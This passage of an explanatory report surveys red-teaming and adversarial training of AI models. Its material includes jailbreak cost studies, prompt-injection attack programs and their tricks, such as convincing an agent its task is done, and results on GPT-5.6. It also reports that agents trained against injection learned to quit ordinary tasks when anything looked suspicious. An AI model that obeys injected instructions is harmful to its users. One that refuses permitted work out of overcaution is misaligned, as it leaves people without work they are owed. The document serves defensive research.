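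These limits also apply only to the methods the team used. Only one entrant fully beat the Anthropic defence in the public contest, but an automated method developed by AISI later beat it too. More hours from the same crowd might never have revealed this weakness.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test of four leading models by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined them with software, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked across every subject tested. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this method would cost more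 than $14,000.

FAR.AI warns that surviving its test doesn't mean a model is secure. The dollar figures assume an attacker with little expertise using FAR.AI's own software. On some models, people who could learn from what worked found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. AISI's results on GPT-5.6 support the warning. According to Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks reported before release, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. The two organisations used different methods and may have tested different versions, so their results don't conflict. But a developer who had seen only FAR.AI's result could easily have overestimated the model's safety.

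An organiser can learn more when a red team finds nothing by also testing the team. For example, the organiser can include versions of the target with known weaknesses, such as a missing safeguard, without telling the team which versions they are. If the team finds six of ten planted weaknesses, it has probably missed about 40% of the real ones that are equally hard to find. If it finds none of the planted weaknesses, its failure to break the real target is almost no evidence of safety.

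## Training models on what red teamers find

Developers also make models harder to break through adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks that worked against it or its predecessors. An attack is more useful for this if it helps the model resist more of the other attacks it might face. A model may learn a lot from the first example of a trick and almost nothing from the thousandth rewording.

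### How the loop works

The process has four steps, which developers repeat:

1. **Collect.** Red teamers attack the current model.
2. **Label.** Someone confirms that each success is real and records what the model should have done.
3. **Retrain.** The developer trains the model on the confirmed attacks, mixed with ordinary examples so that it still does its normal work.
4. **Attack again.** Red teamers look for new attacks on the retrained model, because the old ones mainly test whether it learned those examples.

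Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, adapted this loop from earlier work on secure programming. They first trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to mark messages as safe or offensive. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries for each point, and the points did not affect their pay. After each 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier.

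The crowdworkers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. After the first round, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. That rule explains little of the fall, because fewer than 1% of messages got past the newest classifier but not the original.

The researchers then had crowdworkers write replies within a conversation, where a sentence that is harmless alone can be an insult. When one speaker mentioned a love of reading, for example, a crowdworker replied that reading the menu didn't count. The crowdworkers' average score rose to 2.89, even though they faced the classifier from the end of the third round. That classifier had become much harder to beat with single messages, but part of that gain disappeared when crowdworkers could use the context of a conversation.

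Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who were not trying to fool a classifier. The table gives each classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the classifier misses offensive messages or flags harmless ones.

| Test messages | Original classifier | Retrained on ordinary offensive messages | Retrained on attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
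| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored 0 on the attacks by design, because only messages it misclassified counted as attacks. Retraining on attacks gave by far the best protection against further attacks, but the resulting classifier scored about four points lower on the other two tests than one retrained on ordinary data.

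### Three rounds, then twenty

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried the loop on a reading task. Given a short passage and a statement, a model had to decide whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Crowdworkers wrote statements intended to make the model answer wrongly. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A crowdworker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

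In the first round, 18.3% of the statements produced an error that other people confirmed. The figure was 8.1% in the second round and 8.6% in the third. The third round added news, fiction and other sources, and its rate on Wikipedia passages alone was 6.9%. Adversarial training accounts for only part of the large fall after the first round, because the researchers also switched to a stronger type of model and trained it on another ordinary dataset.

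In a fairer test, Nie and colleagues kept the amount of training data the same by replacing some ordinary examples with adversarial ones. Accuracy rose from 45% to 73% on statements from the first round and from 27% to 42% on those from the third. Accuracy on two ordinary tests changed by at most about half a percentage point.

Three rounds are too few to show the long-term effect of repeated retraining. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran twenty rounds on a simpler version of the task, with only ten passages so that a model could improve quickly. One group of crowdworkers wrote statements without trying to fool a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. Eight researchers separately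 wrote a test of about 1,000 statements on the same passages, without trying to fool any model.

After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was still the most accurate, but it then levelled off while the others kept improving. After twenty rounds, the model trained on attacks against a model that was retrained between rounds was right 84.4% of the time, compared with roughly 79% for the one trained on ordinary statements, a 26% reduction in errors. People were right 93.2% of the time. Training on attacks against a retrained model also worked significantly better than training on attacks against a fixed one, which supports retraining between rounds.

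The attacks cost about twice as much per example, since people took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because the ordinary data had almost stopped helping. They are probably right, though nobody collected the forty rounds of ordinary data that the same money would have bought. A developer who can afford only two or three rounds may do better with ordinary examples.

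### When attacks are worse training data

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, got a less encouraging result from a larger experiment. They had 741 crowdworkers write questions about short Wikipedia passages, randomly assigning some to try to fool one of two models and the rest to write without a model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong.

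The researchers then built three training sets of equal size. If two of the five adversarial questions on a passage had beaten the model, they put those two in the first set. They put two randomly chosen adversarial questions in the second, whether or not those had beaten the model, and two ordinary questions on the same passage in the third. The table shows how often one model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind.

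| Test | Trained on successful attacks | Trained on a random sample of attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions written earlier to beat a similar model | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP, another test written to beat a model | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| News | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| Trivia | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| Biomedical research | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

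Training on attacks made the model better at handling other attacks but worse at most other questions. For another model, BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on attacks on 9 of 12 outside tests, and by more than ten percentage points on six of them.

The random attempts usually made better training data than the successful ones, perhaps partly because the successes misrepresent what people ask. In samples of about 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random attempts and 50 of the successful attacks, so a model trained only on the successes gets little practice with dates. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers noticed the model was good at dates and, with a bonus at stake, asked about something else.

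### Why both results can be true

The studies measured different things. Wallace and colleagues found their improvement on new statements about the ten passages the crowdworkers had used, but on two outside tests, all of their models did about as well as the model they had started with. Neither study found that training on attacks made a model better at reading in general.

Kaushik and colleagues also ran only one round, against fixed models. In the longer experiment, training on ordinary data still worked better after four rounds. Each of Kaushik and colleagues' training sets had at most five questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues had about 700 statements per passage by the end. Attacks are more varied than ordinary examples, so a model may need many of them before it learns a pattern.

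Mixing adversarial and ordinary data also reduces the harm. Kaushik and colleagues added the adversarial questions to 23,100 ordinary ones and compared the results with those from adding more ordinary questions instead. The results matched on more of the outside tests than before, though not on all of them.

A developer defending against attackers trains a model to do better against attacks, and needs to measure and limit any resulting losses on ordinary questions. These experiments provide little evidence about whether training on one kind of attack protects against another, because their adversarial tests resembled the training data. They also used models far weaker than today's.

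### Thousands of copies of one trick

Attack programs can now produce large numbers of successful attacks, so developers need to know how much the extra ones help in training. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with prompt injection. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small AI agent, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

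The researchers trained one copy of the agent on each collection. They attacked both copies on 40 new tasks, using three attack methods not used in training, and recorded the worst result of the three. They repeated the experiment with a second agent, Llama-8B, and with two ways of training. In reward training, the agent earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injected instruction. In imitation training, it copied what the original agent had done when there was no injection. The last column covers a third attack program, PIPETTE, which He and colleagues built.

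| Agent and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks | After PIPETTE's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith had the larger collection for both agents, but its attacks gave weaker protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. Two of those three differences are only one or two tasks, so the evidence comes mainly from the third, which is 19 tasks against 11. If the two sets of 40 results were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks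 had already succeeded on them against the unprotected agent. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in normal use.

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once a program finds a trick, such as persuading the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by using the trick on every task. Both programs had safeguards against repetition, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's creators had already reported that RL-Hammer could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

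To check this explanation, the researchers had an AI model describe how each attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Software grouped the descriptions into techniques. Another AI model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques collected so far explained attacks from an outside source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2 and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE reached about 0.6, because it gets an extra reward when an attack works and the techniques it has already found don't explain it.

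PIPETTE also had the largest collection for both agents, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best protection in all four comparisons, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The collections also differed in size and in how the programs sampled their attacks, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of variety. But other developers have reached a similar view about variety. According to *AutoPI* (2026), the red-teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, although Google has not published figures for how many techniques it covers.

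Programs wrote all of these attacks, so applying the lesson to human data is an inference. People paid per success clearly repeat themselves, but a group of people may still use more techniques than one program does. Nobody has yet trained two matching models, one on a large, repetitive set of human attacks and the other on a smaller, varied set.

The study also shows why a low hijacking rate isn't enough. An agent that gives up whenever something looks suspicious is hard to hijack but of little use. Llama-8B finished 40% of its ordinary tasks before training, but about 16% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. He and colleagues avoided this loss with a more elaborate training method that taught the agent to check whether each planned action served the user's request. With that method, Llama-8B finished 41%.

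### What GPT-Red's attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI has run the loop on a much larger scale. It began training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors with GPT-5.2, and it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself, the attacking model that outscored human red teamers in the comparison described earlier. The table shows how well GPT-5.6 resisted different kinds of prompt injection after training.

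| What GPT-5.6 faced | Share resisted |
| --- | --- |
| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | 100% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in scenarios from that competition | More than 96% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks held out of training | From just over 50% to 89% |

The third row shows the clearest improvement, since GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of those attacks. For the last row, which is the hardest test, OpenAI measured how often each GPT-Red attack worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded from training some datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. All of these tests still contain some grading errors, so even a perfect model might score below 100%.

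GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in more than its adversarial training, so the whole improvement can't be credited to GPT-Red. A smaller experiment gives more direct support. OpenAI trained versions of a smaller model, each against a different attacker: one that was fixed, one that was fixed but could test its drafts, and one that kept learning. The version that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

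The perfect score on human attacks is the least informative figure in the table because people wrote those attacks for older models. The second row covers attacks by GPT-Red, which could test its drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them, and some of these attacks worked.

### Keeping human attacks as a test

A test that replays old attacks is only as hard as those attacks. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the 2025 competition, published 95 attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen but none of the closed models, so any of those closed models would get a perfect score on that set without further training. A report that a model resisted every human attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models those attacks had beaten, and how recently.

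A developer may also have trained its model on the attacks used to test it. The organisers gave each AI company involved the attacks on its own models to help it improve its defences, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company kept its test attacks out of training.

Testing a model on attacks left out of its training may not be enough, because it can learn the writers' habits from their other attacks. Nie and colleagues reserved some crowdworkers for the test and never trained on their work. One model scored 53.7% on the full test and 49.7% on statements from the reserved writers. The researchers call such differences negligible, but four points would matter if a release decision were close. A red team can reserve people in the same way, and can also hold back a whole technique or type of product.

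Even a well-kept test goes out of date. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold regular competitions with new scenarios and the latest models, and aim to update their results every quarter. A developer could do the same on a smaller scale by asking a few people reserved for testing to attack each new version of its model, then moving their older attacks into the training data.

### What to ask of human contributors

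When a program can produce 8,000 working attacks, people add very little by writing another hundred of the same kind. They are more useful if they supply new kinds of attack, realistic settings and reliable labels.

An organiser can encourage new kinds of attack by showing trusted contributors a list of the techniques the program already uses and paying extra for successful attacks that those techniques don't explain. New wording alone should not qualify. Contributors should also add a sentence on why they think the attack worked, as Nie's crowdworkers did, which makes it easier to tell a new technique from an old one.

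Contributors can make the settings realistic by using places they know. A hospital receptionist knows what a referral letter looks like, who can alter one and what problems a wrong booking would cause. New settings can also expose weaknesses that more attacks in an old one would miss, as Dinan's crowdworkers found when they moved from single messages to conversations. Contributors should also write harmless examples that resemble attacks, such as a letter that asks the reader to return a form by Friday. He et al. suspect that some agents learn to stop whenever a document contains anything phrased as an instruction, and these examples could teach them not to.

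Reliable labels, like reliable judging, become more important as models improve. In the second and third rounds of Nie's experiment, other people confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors. Suppose contributors write 1,000 examples and give 30 of them the wrong label. If the model is right 95% of the time, it makes about 49 real errors, but it also disagrees with about 29 of the wrong labels, and each disagreement looks like a successful attack. More than a third of the apparent successes are the contributors' mistakes. If the model is right 99% of the time, the share rises to about three-quarters. Training on the mislabelled examples would teach the model wrong answers, so an organiser who can't have everything checked should start with the apparent successes.
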